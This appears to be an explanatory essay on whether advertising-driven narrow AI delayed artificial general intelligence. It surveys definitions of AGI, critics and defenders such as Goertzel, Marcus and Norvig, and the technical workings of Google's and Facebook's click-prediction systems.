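# Does narrow commercial AI, such as advertising prediction, delay general intelligence?

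## What do narrow AI, general intelligence and statistical approximation mean?

For most of its commercial history, artificial intelligence has been narrow AI, which is software built or trained for one kind of task, such as estimating whether a person will click an advertisement. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be a system able to learn and perform well across a wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones. Critics have long held that the money in narrow prediction, especially in advertising, has slowed the search for general intelligence. Others reply that advertising paid for the computers, software and research behind today's most broadly capable systems. The dispute is partly about budgets and careers, but much of it depends on what people mean by these terms.

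A search engine or social network gives its service away and sells space on the screen to advertisers. Each time a person loads a page, the company runs an automatic auction for that space, and under a common arrangement the winner pays only if the person clicks. The company therefore can't rank bids by price alone. If one advertiser offers $2.00 a click and one viewer in a hundred would click, each showing is worth 2 cents on average. If a rival offers only 50 cents but five viewers in a hundred would click, each showing is worth 2.5 cents, so the lower bid should win. To run the auction well, the company has to estimate how likely this person is to click this advertisement, in a fraction of a second, billions of times a day.

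### From a table of clicks to a prediction

Where does the probability come from? In the simplest case, from counting. Here is an invented record of two advertisements shown to people who had just made one of two searches:

| Advertisement | Last search | Times shown | Clicks | Share clicked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running shoes | marathon training | 2,000 | 80 | 4% |
| Running shoes | mortgage rates | 5,000 | 25 | 0.5% |
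| Home loan | marathon training | 4,000 | 12 | 0.3% |
| Home loan | mortgage rates | 1,000 | 60 | 6% |

When the next person searches for marathon training, the company reads 4% for the shoes from its table. If nothing has changed, about forty of the next thousand such people will click, but the table can't identify which forty. It also contains nothing about feet, races or worn-out soles. This is statistical approximation, which means fitting a function to past data so that its outputs are right on average, without including an explanation for the pattern.

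Real records have far too many columns for plain counting, because most combinations of person, page and advertisement turn up once or never. So engineers fit a function with adjustable numbers, called weights, that can give an answer even for combinations missing from the record. Setting these weights is called training. Most current AI uses neural networks, which are layered functions. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a neural network processes examples during training, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections inside it when it makes mistakes.

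The loss function defines what counts as a mistake by turning each prediction and its outcome into a penalty. A predictor that gave a 4% chance of a click gets a larger penalty than one that gave 10% if the person clicks, and a smaller one if the person doesn't. Under the usual loss function, cross-entropy loss, a constant prediction of exactly 4% gets the lowest total penalty for the table's top row. Developers also use cross-entropy loss to train language models, the systems behind chatbots, which first learn to predict the next piece of text. The loss function alone therefore doesn't distinguish the narrow systems from the broad ones.

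A low loss on past clicks shows that a predictor does well on familiar cases. It doesn't show how well the predictor would do if the shoe shop started selling kayaks, or if a pandemic cancelled every marathon. The table has no row for kayaks, and its 4% for shoes would be out of date once the marathons were cancelled. A fitted function would still produce a number for kayaks. That number might be good if kayak buyers resemble runners in ways the data happened to capture, but the output wouldn't show whether it was. An advertising company can tolerate this because it can retrain on yesterday's clicks. Handling unfamiliar cases is central to general intelligence, though people who call a system "general" don't always mean that it can do so. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) lists eight notions of generality in machine learning,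 including performance on data unlike the training data and, separately, variety of tasks.

### Narrow and general

A narrow AI system can be very good at its one task. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) gives the example of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best players at the board game Go. On a scale from DeepMind researchers that grades performance separately from generality, AlphaGo counts as "Virtuoso Narrow AI", where virtuoso means the 99th percentile of skilled adults. *Generative AI vs. AGI* (Goertzel, 2023) adds that people typically have to reprogram or reconfigure a narrow system after even a small change of context or specification. AlphaGo, for example, could not have switched to draughts without such changes.

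Human beings are the one example of general intelligence that nearly everybody accepts. An accountant who has never kept bees can read a book, ask a neighbour for advice, learn from a failed first season and do better the next year, all without being redesigned for beekeeping.

Language models are harder to classify than AlphaGo or the accountant because they fall between the two. They can summarise a report, write code and answer questions about chemistry, and the 2026 safety report calls such systems general-purpose AI. Its predecessor, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), warns against confusing general-purpose AI with AGI. Goertzel popularised the term AGI by putting it on the cover of a 2005 book, though the physicist Mark Gubrud had used it in 1997. In 2023, Goertzel argued that language models were still narrow. He said their scope only looks general because it covers so much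 of what people have put on the internet, and he proposed calling them "closed-scope" instead.

Whether a system counts as generally intelligent depends on the definition, and researchers use several. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) collected definitions from psychologists and other researchers and summarized their common features as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An environment is anything that takes the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. One of their examples is a game in which the player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess one every time. If the coins are biased, an intelligent player notices after some rounds and changes the guess. Legg and Hutter stress that environments may contain situations nobody could have anticipated. Their formal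 measure adds up an agent's expected reward over all computable environments, giving more weight to simpler ones. A model that predicts ad clicks does well in one environment, and making it more accurate there barely raises its total score.

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, defines AGI in economic terms in its 2018 Charter, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point out that this definition, unlike most others, does not explicitly stress generality. They also cite press reports of an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft under which AGI is reached when OpenAI's systems can generate at least $100 billion in profits. Taken literally as a definition, this would count a click predictor as AGI if it could earn that much, because it sets no requirement for breadth.

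A third approach is to give AI the sort of tests that psychologists give people. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an AI matches "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It splits cognition into ten abilities, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing, each worth a tenth of the score. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, scored 27%. GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%, with full marks in mathematics and zero for storing new long-term memories. The paper states that it measures human-level AI, not "economy-level AI", so a system could do most paid work and still fall short of 100%, and even a very profitable click predictor would score close to zero.

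The same machine can count as AGI under one of these definitions but not under another. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) uses five families of definition to assess the claim that current systems are AGI because they beat a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. The claim held only under the definitions based on task performance. Under the economic definitions, it could not be decided without evidence that AI was replacing labour. It failed under the definitions based on psychological tests, and under that of François Chollet, a researcher who defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills and who built the ARC-AGI puzzles to test it.

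That exercise used evidence from 2024 and 2025, when the best entry in the ARC-AGI competition solved 24% of a private set of puzzles. Its verdicts may not hold for the systems of late 2026, but the disagreement over what to measure would remain even if they were revised.

### The 2026 exchange in *Nature*

*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature* in February, argues that current language models already have general intelligence. It starts from a common informal definition, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, and asks for both breadth and depth. Erika Johnson, summarising the essay for the University of California, explains breadth as ability across domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth as strong performance within each. Chen and colleagues do not think general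 intelligence requires perfection, mastery of every task, a human-like mechanism, superhuman ability, a body or independent goals. They judge machines by their behaviour, as people judge one another.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus deny that AGI has arrived in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of their reply in *Nature*. They define AGI as robust, flexible competence across a wide range of environments, with transfer to novel situations. They reject definitions based on economic output or success on fixed sets of tests, and they describe language models as increasingly sophisticated statistical approximations. They argue that correct output is not enough to establish general intelligence, because very different processes can produce the same output.

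The philosopher Tim Maudlin argued in a comment under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* that a big enough look-up table could in principle handle any task typed at a keyboard, but nobody would call the table intelligent. The click table above is a much smaller table of the same kind.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues appeal to Legg and Hutter for the original meaning of general intelligence, but Legg and Hutter define intelligence by its effects and leave open how the agent works inside. By their measure, a statistical approximation that achieved goals in enough environments would be intelligent. The critics add a requirement for the right kind of inner process, which needs its own defence. Their argument is stronger when they require competence in novel situations, because that requirement does come from Legg and Hutter.

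### Three claims, and compared with what?

The case against advertising AI combines three claims. The sufficiency claim is that advertising does not need general cognition, because statistical approximation predicts clicks well enough to make a company rich. The diversion claim is that the business takes money, computers and talented people away from the search for general intelligence. The dead-end claim is that improving such systems never leads to general intelligence.

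Each of these claims can be true without the others, though people tend to accept or reject them together. Sufficiency alone causes no delay. Scheduling lifts in a tall building also needs no general cognition, and nobody thinks it holds back AGI. Diversion could be the only true claim if predicting clicks takes a rich understanding of people and advertising systems are slowly becoming more general, but the same engineers would have got there sooner by working on something else. The dead-end claim could also be true alone, if winning the last few clicks takes an understanding that click predictors will never acquire and the people who build them would otherwise have gone to hedge funds.

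Saying that advertising delayed general intelligence means that general intelligence would have arrived earlier without the advertising business. Judging that claim requires a counterfactual, an account of what the same money, people and computers would have done otherwise. Suppose a company employs 1,000 engineers on click prediction. If 100 of them would otherwise have done research on general AI and the other 900 would have written software for banks, the research loses 100 people. If the company's profits also pay for 300 general AI researchers who would not otherwise be in the field, the research gains 200 people on balance. If 500 of the engineers would otherwise have done that research, the same company would instead reduce it by 200 people on balance. Head counts are a crude measure, since one researcher with a good idea may contribute more than a hundred without one.

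The choice of definition also affects what counts as the arrival of AGI, and therefore what could be delayed. Chen and colleagues hold that AGI had arrived by February 2026, in the form of language models. On their definition, advertising profits that paid for language models contributed to general intelligence, and the question is whether those models would have come sooner or later without the advertising business. Quattrociocchi and colleagues hold that AGI still lies ahead and that language models are themselves statistical approximations. If so, the same spending may have moved people and computers from one kind of work that does not lead directly to general intelligence to another.

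## Who has argued that commercial AI holds back general intelligence, and why?

In 2007 Ben Goertzel was running Novamente, a small company that hoped to build AGI. People kept telling him that Google must have a secret AGI project, so when he went there to give a talk he looked for signs of one. He found none, and his blog post from that week, *Is Google Secretly Creating an AGI?*, explains why he didn't expect Google to build general intelligence at all. The argument goes roughly like this:

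1. Google hires excellent coders, and its approach to AI relies on data, including text, maps and clicks on ads.
2. General intelligence is mainly a conceptual problem. Solving it takes an understanding of cognition, and good code and plentiful data can't replace that.
3. Companies grow large by making practical things that earn money quickly, which encourages a culture of code and data.
4. So Google won't build AGI unless it runs the project on a very different culture. If it ever gets one, it will buy it.

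The conclusion depends on the second step, the dead-end claim, which Goertzel states as a conviction but doesn't argue for in the post.

Goertzel's support for the diversion claim is weaker than it first looks. He wished, for society's sake, that Google would devote its money and hardware to AGI. But he also thought Google could start an AGI effort at any time, at a trivial cost for a company of its size. If that was right, advertising was not using up money that AGI needed. On this account, Google lacked interest and the right sort of people. A friend who had interviewed for a job there told him that the company had plenty of money and engineers but too few thinkers.

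The evidence was one visit, some conversations and that friend's interview. Goertzel also admitted that Google's indifference suited his own company.

### What people at Google thought they were doing

Larry Page, Google's co-founder, had described the company's work very differently in a 2000 interview (Academy of Achievement, *Larry Page*). He called artificial intelligence "the ultimate version of Google" and said a perfect search engine would understand everything on the web and exactly what the user wanted. He said Google was nowhere near that but could get "incrementally closer", and that its staff were working on this.

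At Stanford in May 2002, he went further. According to *Google Speaks*, he said Google would fulfil its mission only when its search engine was "AI-complete". Computer scientists call a problem AI-complete if solving it fully would mean solving artificial intelligence as a whole. According to a rough transcript in Stanford eCorner's *Envisioning the Future for Google* (2002), his reason was that a search engine able to answer any question could do basically anything.

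On this argument, perfect search requires general intelligence and engineers can approach perfect search step by step, so ordinary commercial work on search is work on AI. This directly contradicts the dead-end claim. The first premise is fairly safe, since people type every kind of question into a search box. The premise that engineers can get there step by step is much less safe. *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think* (Somers, 2013) notes that Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook compares this kind of progress to trying to reach the moon by climbing a tree, where the climber can report steady progress all the way to the top of the tree.

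Page was also talking about search, not the advertisements next to it. Answering any question might require general intelligence even if choosing the ad requires only a click table. So Page could be right that search leads to general intelligence, and the critics could still be right that advertising doesn't need it.

Norvig, then Google's director of research, offered a more modest defence when he introduced Goertzel's talk. The only record is Goertzel's account, which he warns is a paraphrase from memory. In it, Page asks whether Google should be doing something about "Strong AI", so Norvig enters human-level intelligence in the planning software for the year 2030. Within the hour somebody adds a Macintosh version, due 90 days later. More seriously, Goertzel reports that Norvig saw himself as building useful tools that would speed up the work of later AGI researchers. This defence requires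 only that the by-products of search and click prediction be useful to whoever builds general intelligence, even if those systems never become general themselves.

Page and Goertzel also disagreed about what building general intelligence would take. A few months before Goertzel's visit, Page told a scientific conference that AI would need a lot of computation and less in the way of clever algorithms (Modha 2007, *Google and AI*). He reasoned that the brain's program can't be very complicated, because human DNA compresses to about 600 megabytes. According to a transcript in *Google Founder*, he added that some people at Google were really trying to build artificial intelligence on a large scale. Goertzel came away from his visit with the opposite impression. Perhaps Page was exaggerating, or perhaps the two men meant different things by "artificial intelligence".

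### "An easier problem"

Goertzel thought Google had too little interest in cognition. Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, thought most AI researchers had lost interest in it decades earlier.

Somers's profile in *The Atlantic* describes Hofstadter's research group, which worked on $100,000 a year. One of Hofstadter's early programs, Jumbo, unscrambled words like those in newspaper puzzles. Somers took four minutes to write a program that did the same job by checking every order of the letters against a dictionary. Hofstadter spent two years on his because he wanted it to form and break up clusters of letters the way he had noticed his own mind doing.

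For Hofstadter, the purpose of AI is to find out how thinking works. In his view, programs such as Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, succeed by avoiding that question, so their success isn't progress in AI. Deep Blue could examine up to 330 million positions a second, which reveals nothing about how Kasparov sees a chessboard. The conclusion follows from Hofstadter's premise about AI's purpose, but people who want useful machines needn't accept that premise. Norvig said of Hofstadter's problem, "I guess I wanted to do an easier problem." Dave Ferrucci, who led the team behind IBM's quiz-show program Watson, told Somers that he found Hofstadter's work inspiring but wanted to build systems that do something, and he doubted that theories of cognition were the short path to that.

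The commercial part of the case comes mostly from Somers. He writes that serving a billion customers pushes Google to choose expediency over understanding, and that success is insidious because engineers can feed in billions of examples of a hard problem when they should be working through it. His main example is translation. In 1988 IBM began a project called Candide, which learned from 2.2 million pairs of English and French sentences, mostly from Canadian parliamentary debates. It translated adequately without being given rules of grammar or an account of meaning, which illustrates the sufficiency claim. Somers makes the diversion claim when he adds that such results tempt people to stop working on the harder question.

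Somers's own account makes it hard to blame advertising, though, because it has AI turning to practical work long before Google existed. In 1969 Congress required the Defense Department to support only research with a direct military use. By the early 1980s much of AI had become a branch of software engineering, aimed at particular buyers. One program helped designers choose materials for building foundations, and another summarised telephone-cable maintenance reports. Without advertising, a typical AI engineer of 2005 might well have been writing similar software, and it seems less likely that many would have joined Hofstadter in Bloomington.

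### Good enough for advertising

Gary Marcus, one of the three critics in the 2026 *Nature* exchange, gave a reason why advertising in particular might push AI in the wrong direction. In *Is Big Data Taking Us Closer to the Deeper Questions* (2016), he pointed out that errors matter little in some products. A recommendation engine that suggests three books you like and a fourth you don't does little harm, but a household robot can't put the cat in the dishwasher even once. At an MIT seminar in November 2017, summarised in MIT IDE's *Gary Marcus Probes AI's Limitations* (2017), he said that 80% accuracy might be acceptable for advertising or recommendations but not for medical diagnosis or driverless cars.

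Marcus argued that large data sets and fast machines have made brute-force methods profitable, and that mistakes do little harm in many of the profitable uses. The same methods fail where data are scarce. His example was a Google captioning system that could recognise a dog catching a Frisbee but described a street sign with stickers on it as a refrigerator with food in it. Understanding language, working safely in a home and reading the scientific literature all involve countless cases like that sign. So the field gets stuck at what Marcus called a local maximum, where every small change makes results worse even though a very different approach would work better.

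This is the most complete version of the case because it contains all three claims: commercial uses can be profitable despite mistakes (sufficiency), the methods won't work in unfamiliar cases (dead end), and they attract money and researchers in the meantime (diversion). Marcus also described a "huge drain" of academics into industry, which offered better pay, data and computers. The second claim is the most open to doubt. It assumes that larger networks with more data would keep failing at things like recognizing street signs with stickers on them, and in 2016 nobody had tried networks and data sets of anything like today's size.

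Gary Marcus criticised the focus on advertising most directly in a *New York Times* op-ed of July 2017. Picciano reprinted a long passage from it in a blog post titled *Gary Marx* (a misspelling of Marcus's name). Marcus argued that university labs are too small to build something like a machine that reads. Corporate labs are big enough, he wrote, but quarterly reports push them towards narrow problems "like optimizing advertisement placement", which are unlikely to yield major breakthroughs. He wanted something like CERN, the European physics laboratory, with thousands of scientists and billions of dollars. Picciano disagreed about the companies and expected at least one of them to produce major breakthroughs within ten to fifteen years.

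The comparison with CERN may exaggerate the delay, because it measures the field against the best institution one can imagine rather than against what would have existed without the advertising business. Advertising would have set the field back a great deal if governments had been about to fund a CERN for AI and advertising had prevented it, but Marcus doesn't suggest that this happened.

His later criticism suggests that advertising was never quite his main concern. In 2019 he wrote an essay in *Wired* about DeepMind, an AGI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, after the lab reported a yearly loss of $572 million. *DeepMind Results Raise Questions* summarises the essay, in which he suggested that the lab's focus on deep reinforcement learning, where a neural network learns from rewards by trial and error, was a dead end. DeepMind was the kind of ambitious corporate lab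 that his op-ed had found missing, and it was not in the business of placing ads. In Carnegie Council's *Time for an Honest Scientific Discourse on AI & Deep Learning* (2021), he said that researchers should stop putting all their attention on large language models. He objects to deep learning as a method, and that objection does not depend on advertising. His alternative even attracted a commercial buyer when Uber acquired Geometric Intelligence, the company he had helped found to work on learning from small amounts of data.

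### Why more of the same might not be enough

Erik Larson, a computer scientist and entrepreneur, gave the dead-end claim a philosophical basis in his 2021 book *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence*. He distinguishes three kinds of inference. Deduction draws out what the premises already contain, induction generalises from past cases, and abduction, a term from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, means guessing an explanation for something. For example, you might come home to a wet kitchen floor and suspect the washing machine, though you have never seen it leak. Larson argues that machine learning is induction, that nobody knows how to program abduction in general, and that no amount of induction can produce it. He concludes that success in narrow applications doesn't build towards general intelligence, however much money it makes. He also makes a version of the diversion claim, that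 a fixation on big data discourages new ideas.

The click table is simple induction, so Larson's description fits it well. But he can't infer what a trained system can do just from how people train it. Training that only adjusts weights to fit examples might still produce a system that guesses at explanations, if doing so helps it fit the examples. To rule this out, Larson needs a reason other than that training is inductive.

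In *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet*, Voss and Jovanović (2023) argue that the problem lies in how people work. Peter Voss, Goertzel and Shane Legg had together chosen the title of the book that popularised the term AGI. Even a team that sincerely wants to build AGI can fall into what the paper calls the "Narrow AI Trap". Suppose the team needs its system to answer questions about tax. It could build a system that learns tax law by reading, as a new employee would, or its engineers could study tax themselves and prepare rules and examples that produce the right answers. The second way is much faster, and the team has to give investors a demonstration soon. The system then answers correctly, but the engineers supplied the intelligence that solved the problem. If the team makes the same choice every time, it ends up with a collection of narrow systems.

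Voss and Jovanović argue that researchers are being diverted from AGI, but they don't single out advertising. They blame academics' need to publish, companies' need for impressive demonstrations, and everyone's wish to beat existing benchmarks, on which an early AGI would probably do badly. They also say that of tens of thousands of AI researchers, only a tiny number work directly on AGI. They don't give the number, but they count only work that is an identified step in an overall plan for reaching AGI. This excludes research on generative AI, including language models. Someone who thinks that language models do lead to AGI would count thousands of the same researchers as working on it, so the size of the diversion depends on whether language models are in fact a dead end.

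Voss and Jovanović prefer cognitive architectures, which are software designs that try to include all the parts a mind needs. People have worked on these for decades. Voss and Jovanović concede that none has shown enough commercial promise to attract much money, which they blame partly on inefficient, overly modular designs and the lack of a deep theory of learning. More funding might have fixed those faults, or it might have produced more designs with the same faults. Voss, like Goertzel and Marcus, has his own company in the field. That is a reason to treat his view of competing approaches with some caution, though people who believe in a neglected approach do tend to start companies.

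### How the forecasts turned out

Goertzel's prediction that Google would buy an AGI seemed correct in 2014, when Google bought DeepMind. Legg had co-founded DeepMind, which aimed to build general intelligence and had developed outside Google's culture of code and data. But Google also developed important techniques itself. In 2017 its staff published the transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models. OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Science* also credits Google with two other key techniques for language modelling, word2vec and BERT, while noting that many of the underlying ideas came from universities and public research. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its in-house AI group, and the combined laboratory makes Gemini, Google's main language model.

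That result counts against Goertzel's view that a company with Google's culture had little to contribute, though it doesn't show that the culture was ideal. OpenAI, which had no advertising business, released ChatGPT in late 2022, and Google spent months rushing to release its own model, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) recounts in *In 2000 Larry Page said Google was 'nowhere near' the ultimate search*. Google's researchers had published the central invention behind ChatGPT five years earlier. One could argue that Google was too comfortable with its existing business to use that invention, which would be a different criticism from Goertzel's. Anyone who denies that language models are a step towards AGI can also say that Goertzel's forecast remains untested.

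The transformer also weakens the argument in Marcus's op-ed. Google's researchers released their paper on it in June 2017, the month before he wrote that corporate labs were unlikely to produce major breakthroughs. Picciano's reply has held up better. The transformer shows that a company funded by advertising can produce a breakthrough, but it doesn't show that predicting clicks leads to one, because it came out of work on translation rather than ad placement.

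Page's bet on computation did well. In Info-Tech Research Group's interview *AGI Is Here*, Norvig says that scaling up data and processing power, with a few very clever ideas for algorithms, made a difference he had not anticipated. As a graduate student in the 1980s, he had expected that researchers would have to work out how the mind works. Instead, they trained a network that was close to a blank slate on billions of words, and it worked. "I think nobody really anticipated that that would work," he says. This supports his old idea that commercial tools would help later researchers, but not the idea that the toolmakers foresaw where their work would lead.

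Norvig now goes further, arguing in an article with Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, that AGI is already here. He compares today's models to ENIAC, the 1945 computer, which was slow, clunky and short of memory but fully general, because people could program it for tasks its designers had never considered. He thinks AI became general in the same way in about 2022. That is eight years earlier than the date in the planning software's joke, though the joke was about human-level intelligence and Norvig's claim is only about generality. His position resembles that of Chen and colleagues, and Quattrociocchi and colleagues would reject it for the same reasons. If he is right, the people who built useful tools did help to produce general intelligence, and the dead-end claim is wrong about commercial AI as a whole, though it could still be right about click predictors.

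Page was only partly right that search would improve by steps until it became AI. Since May 2025 Google Search has included an "AI Mode" in which Gemini answers questions in ordinary language, and Quiroz-Gutierrez suggests that this may be the closest Google has come to Page's vision. But Google did this by adding a different kind of system, after a competitor had shown how popular one could be, rather than by gradually refining its ranking of web links.

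Somers predicted that giving Google Translate a trillion documents instead of ten billion would be unlikely to make it as good as a human translator. He said the same of question-answering, reading and writing. Norvig had told him that more data still helped, but less than it used to. Nobody ran quite that experiment, because in 2016 Google replaced the old statistical method with neural networks, and the translations improved sharply almost immediately. Somers may well have been right about the old system, but he was wrong to assume that getting past its limits required understanding human thought. Hofstadter kept criticising Google Translate, telling Quartz in its *Q&A* that its output wasn't crafted by anything with understanding. But in a 2023 interview, he said that AI's progress was causing some of his core beliefs to collapse. He can still say that language models don't explain how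 people think, which was the question he cared about.

Marcus said in 2016 that AI was nowhere near being able to summarise an article "in a way that you trust". This was fair at the time. Language models now summarise articles routinely, and they came from deep learning and big data, which Marcus had called the wrong direction. That counts heavily against his claim about direction. Whether people can trust the summaries is harder to settle, because it depends on the reader and the stakes. Someone skimming the news can tolerate a mistake that would ruin a legal brief. Marcus is still critical. He wrote in Fortune (2025) that hallucinations, which are confident false statements, still plagued even the newest systems. Ma (2026) quotes him as saying that a reliable form of AI might be worth the money going into data centres, but that betting on the present version is premature.

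His list of tasks that forgive errors has grown since 2016, when it was book recommendations. By 2025, according to Energy Daily, he was saying that generative AI was useful where occasional errors don't matter much, and his examples were coding and brainstorming. If writing software now belongs on that list, a product's tolerance for mistakes is weak evidence of how narrow the system behind it is.

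Voss and Jovanović's prediction is the most recent and the hardest to judge. They called it extremely unlikely that language models would grow into AGI with relatively minor enhancements, partly because the models can't keep learning over a lifetime. In 2025, GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory on a test by Hendrycks and colleagues, which gave the prediction some support, but the model's overall score was more than double GPT-4's.

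## How does an advertising system predict clicks, and how much must it understand?

The sufficiency claim is the easiest of the three to check, because several companies have published descriptions of their systems. Blake, Nosko and Tadelis report in *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (2014) that Google took in $46 billion in 2012, 95% of it from advertising. In 2013, Google's engineers explained how they predicted clicks on search ads. If that system worked without general cognition, at least one company became very rich without it.

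### Google's system in 2013

*Ad Click Prediction* (McMahan, Holt and colleagues, 2013) describes the software Google was then using. When someone searches for "marathon training", Google first collects the ads whose advertisers have chosen matching keywords. For each ad, the software estimates the probability that the person will click if Google shows it. An auction then combines these estimates with the advertisers' bids to decide which ads appear, in what order and at what price.

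To make an estimate, the software turns the search and the ad into a list of features. Many are yes-or-no facts, such as whether the search contains a certain word. There are billions of possible features, but usually only a few hundred apply to any one case. Engineers call such data sparse. The software can skip every absent feature, so each estimate takes little computation.

Each feature has a weight. The software adds up the weights of the features that are present to get a score, z, and converts the score into a probability:

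p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

This method is logistic regression. A score of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and a large negative score gives one close to zero. Here are some invented weights for the running-shoe ad:

| Feature | Weight |
|---|---|
| Starting score, the same for every case | −5.0 |
| Search contains "marathon" | +0.4 |
| Ad contains "shoes" | +0.2 |
| Search contains "marathon" and ad contains "shoes" | +1.2 |
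| Total | −3.2 |

A score of −3.2 gives a probability of about 3.9%. Most of the rise from the starting score comes from the combined feature in the fourth row, which is the closest this model comes to representing the fact that runners need shoes. But the weight of 1.2 only records that people who typed one word tended to click on ads containing the other. Ling, Deng and colleagues (2017), in *Model Ensemble for Click Prediction in Bing Search Ads*, write that logistic regression "essentially works by memorization". Their example is a feature that switches on when a search contains "car" and the ad's title contains "vehicle". Such a feature can't help with a pair of words that have never appeared together.

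After showing the ad, the software adjusts each weight in proportion to the gap between the outcome (1 for a click, 0 otherwise) and the prediction. Here, a click leaves a gap of 0.961 and raises all four weights, while a non-click leaves a gap of 0.039 and lowers them. One click therefore moves the weights about as far as 25 non-clicks, so if roughly one person in 26 clicks, the changes cancel out and the weights settle. The prediction then matches the observed click rate, but the procedure has not addressed why people click at that rate.

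Google made these adjustments online, meaning that the software learned from each example once, as it arrived, so its predictions could follow changes in what people clicked. Because clicks are rare and more informative than non-clicks, Google also threw away many of the searches in which nobody clicked an ad. If it kept one in ten of those, it counted each one ten times to avoid inflating the predicted click rates.

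The learning algorithm was FTRL-Proximal, short for "Follow The (Proximally) Regularized Leader". It works much like the simple rule above but also keeps the model small, which mattered because Google had to copy it to many data centres. The simple rule leaves almost every feature with a tiny weight. FTRL-Proximal keeps an adjusted running total of the pushes on each feature and holds the weight at exactly zero until the total passes a threshold, so a feature that appeared only twice is unlikely to get a weight. In some of Google's models, half of the distinct features occurred only once in billions of examples. A cruder rule, which ignored each feature until it had appeared a set number of times, needed about three times as many nonzero weights to reach the same accuracy.

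Some features also have far more evidence behind them than others. In slides for the paper, McMahan and colleagues compare a million examples of English searches in the United States with a hundred examples of Icelandic searches in Iceland. If the software adjusts all weights in small steps, it never learns the Icelandic ones. If it uses large steps, the American ones fluctuate wildly. Google gave each feature its own step size, which shrinks as evidence accumulates. This made the model 11.2% less likely to rank an unclicked ad above a clicked one, when the engineers considered 1% a large improvement.

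The last stage before the auction is calibration. If people click 3% of the time when the model predicts 4%, a separate layer learns to turn 4% into 3%. This matters because the auction multiplies the probabilities by bids. If the model overestimates clicks for one group of ads and not another, the first group wins auctions it should lose. Calibration can't guarantee accurate predictions, though, because the predictions determine which ads people see and therefore which clicks the model learns from next. An ad with a low early estimate may never be shown enough to correct that estimate, so Google sometimes has to show ads it has little data on.

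The software can do all this without understanding shoes, but people supply a good deal of understanding. The searcher types in what they want, and the advertiser works out which searches suit the product. Google's engineers built and labelled thousands of input signals, which hundreds of models used. This resembles the shortcut that Voss and Jovanović described, in which the finished system gets credit for the engineers' thinking. The 2013 system supports the sufficiency claim, but partly because many people had already done the work that needed general intelligence.

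Search is also an unusually favourable case for predicting clicks, because the person has just said what they are looking for, whereas people scrolling through Facebook haven't typed a search.

### Facebook's system in 2014

*Practical Lessons from Predicting Clicks on Ads at Facebook* (2014) describes a system that served more than 750 million daily users and over a million advertisers. It combined logistic regression with decision trees. A decision tree sorts cases through a series of questions, such as whether a person has clicked an ad in the past week and, if so, whether it was for sports goods. Each route through the questions ends at a different leaf, and logistic regression uses each leaf as a feature with its own weight.

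This lets the trees find useful combinations, like the marathon and the shoes, that an engineer would otherwise have to think of. Facebook's combined model predicted clicks over 3% better than either method alone.

The inputs mattered more than the method. Features that recorded the history of the user or the ad "dominate other types of features", according to the paper. Once Facebook had those features and the right kind of model, other choices, such as how fresh the data were, made little difference, though even small gains were worth having at that scale. Microsoft used similar records for its Bing search engine. Ling and colleagues describe features that count how often people saw and clicked a particular ad after a particular search in the previous six months.

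This finding is good evidence for the sufficiency claim. If someone has clicked on three ads for running shoes this month, Facebook doesn't need to know whether they are training for a race or like bright colours. But the finding is evidence about which inputs are useful, and a system that understood people well would also benefit from a record of what they had done. It doesn't show how much more a better model could learn from that record. It also helps little with new users or new ads, which have hardly any record.

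Advertising companies have since replaced both systems with neural networks, recently including transformers, so the two papers show only how little understanding was enough to predict clicks in 2013 and 2014.

### What a click leaves unexplained

How much could greater understanding add? The loss function gives part of the answer, because cross-entropy loss splits into two parts. Suppose that among people with a certain set of features, a fraction r will click, and the model predicts p. The average loss is then

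[−r ln r − (1 − r) ln(1 − r)] + [r ln(r/p) + (1 − r) ln((1 − r)/(1 − p))]

The first bracket is the irreducible uncertainty. It contains only r, so no change to the model can reduce it. The second bracket is the predictor's own error, which is zero when p equals r and positive otherwise. *Brier-UDAM for Paired Prediction-Rule Comparisons* (2026) derives the same kind of split for a squared-error penalty, so the result isn't specific to logarithms.

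If exactly 4% of a group of runners click on an ad, a prediction of 4% gives the minimum average loss, 0.168 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). A prediction of 10%, two and a half times the true rate, gives a loss of 0.193. Only 0.025 of that comes from the prediction's error, and the remaining 87% would remain whatever the model predicted. A prediction of 3.6% adds only 0.0002 to the minimum.

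Clicks are so uncertain because they depend on things that no advertising company records, such as a phone ringing just as the ad appears or a pair of shoes bought in a shop on Saturday. Of two people with identical features, one may click and the other may not. This noise also affects which methods work. McMahan and colleagues at Google tried dropout, which was new at the time and had done well in image recognition, but it usually made click predictions worse. They attributed this to the sparse features and noisy labels in their data.

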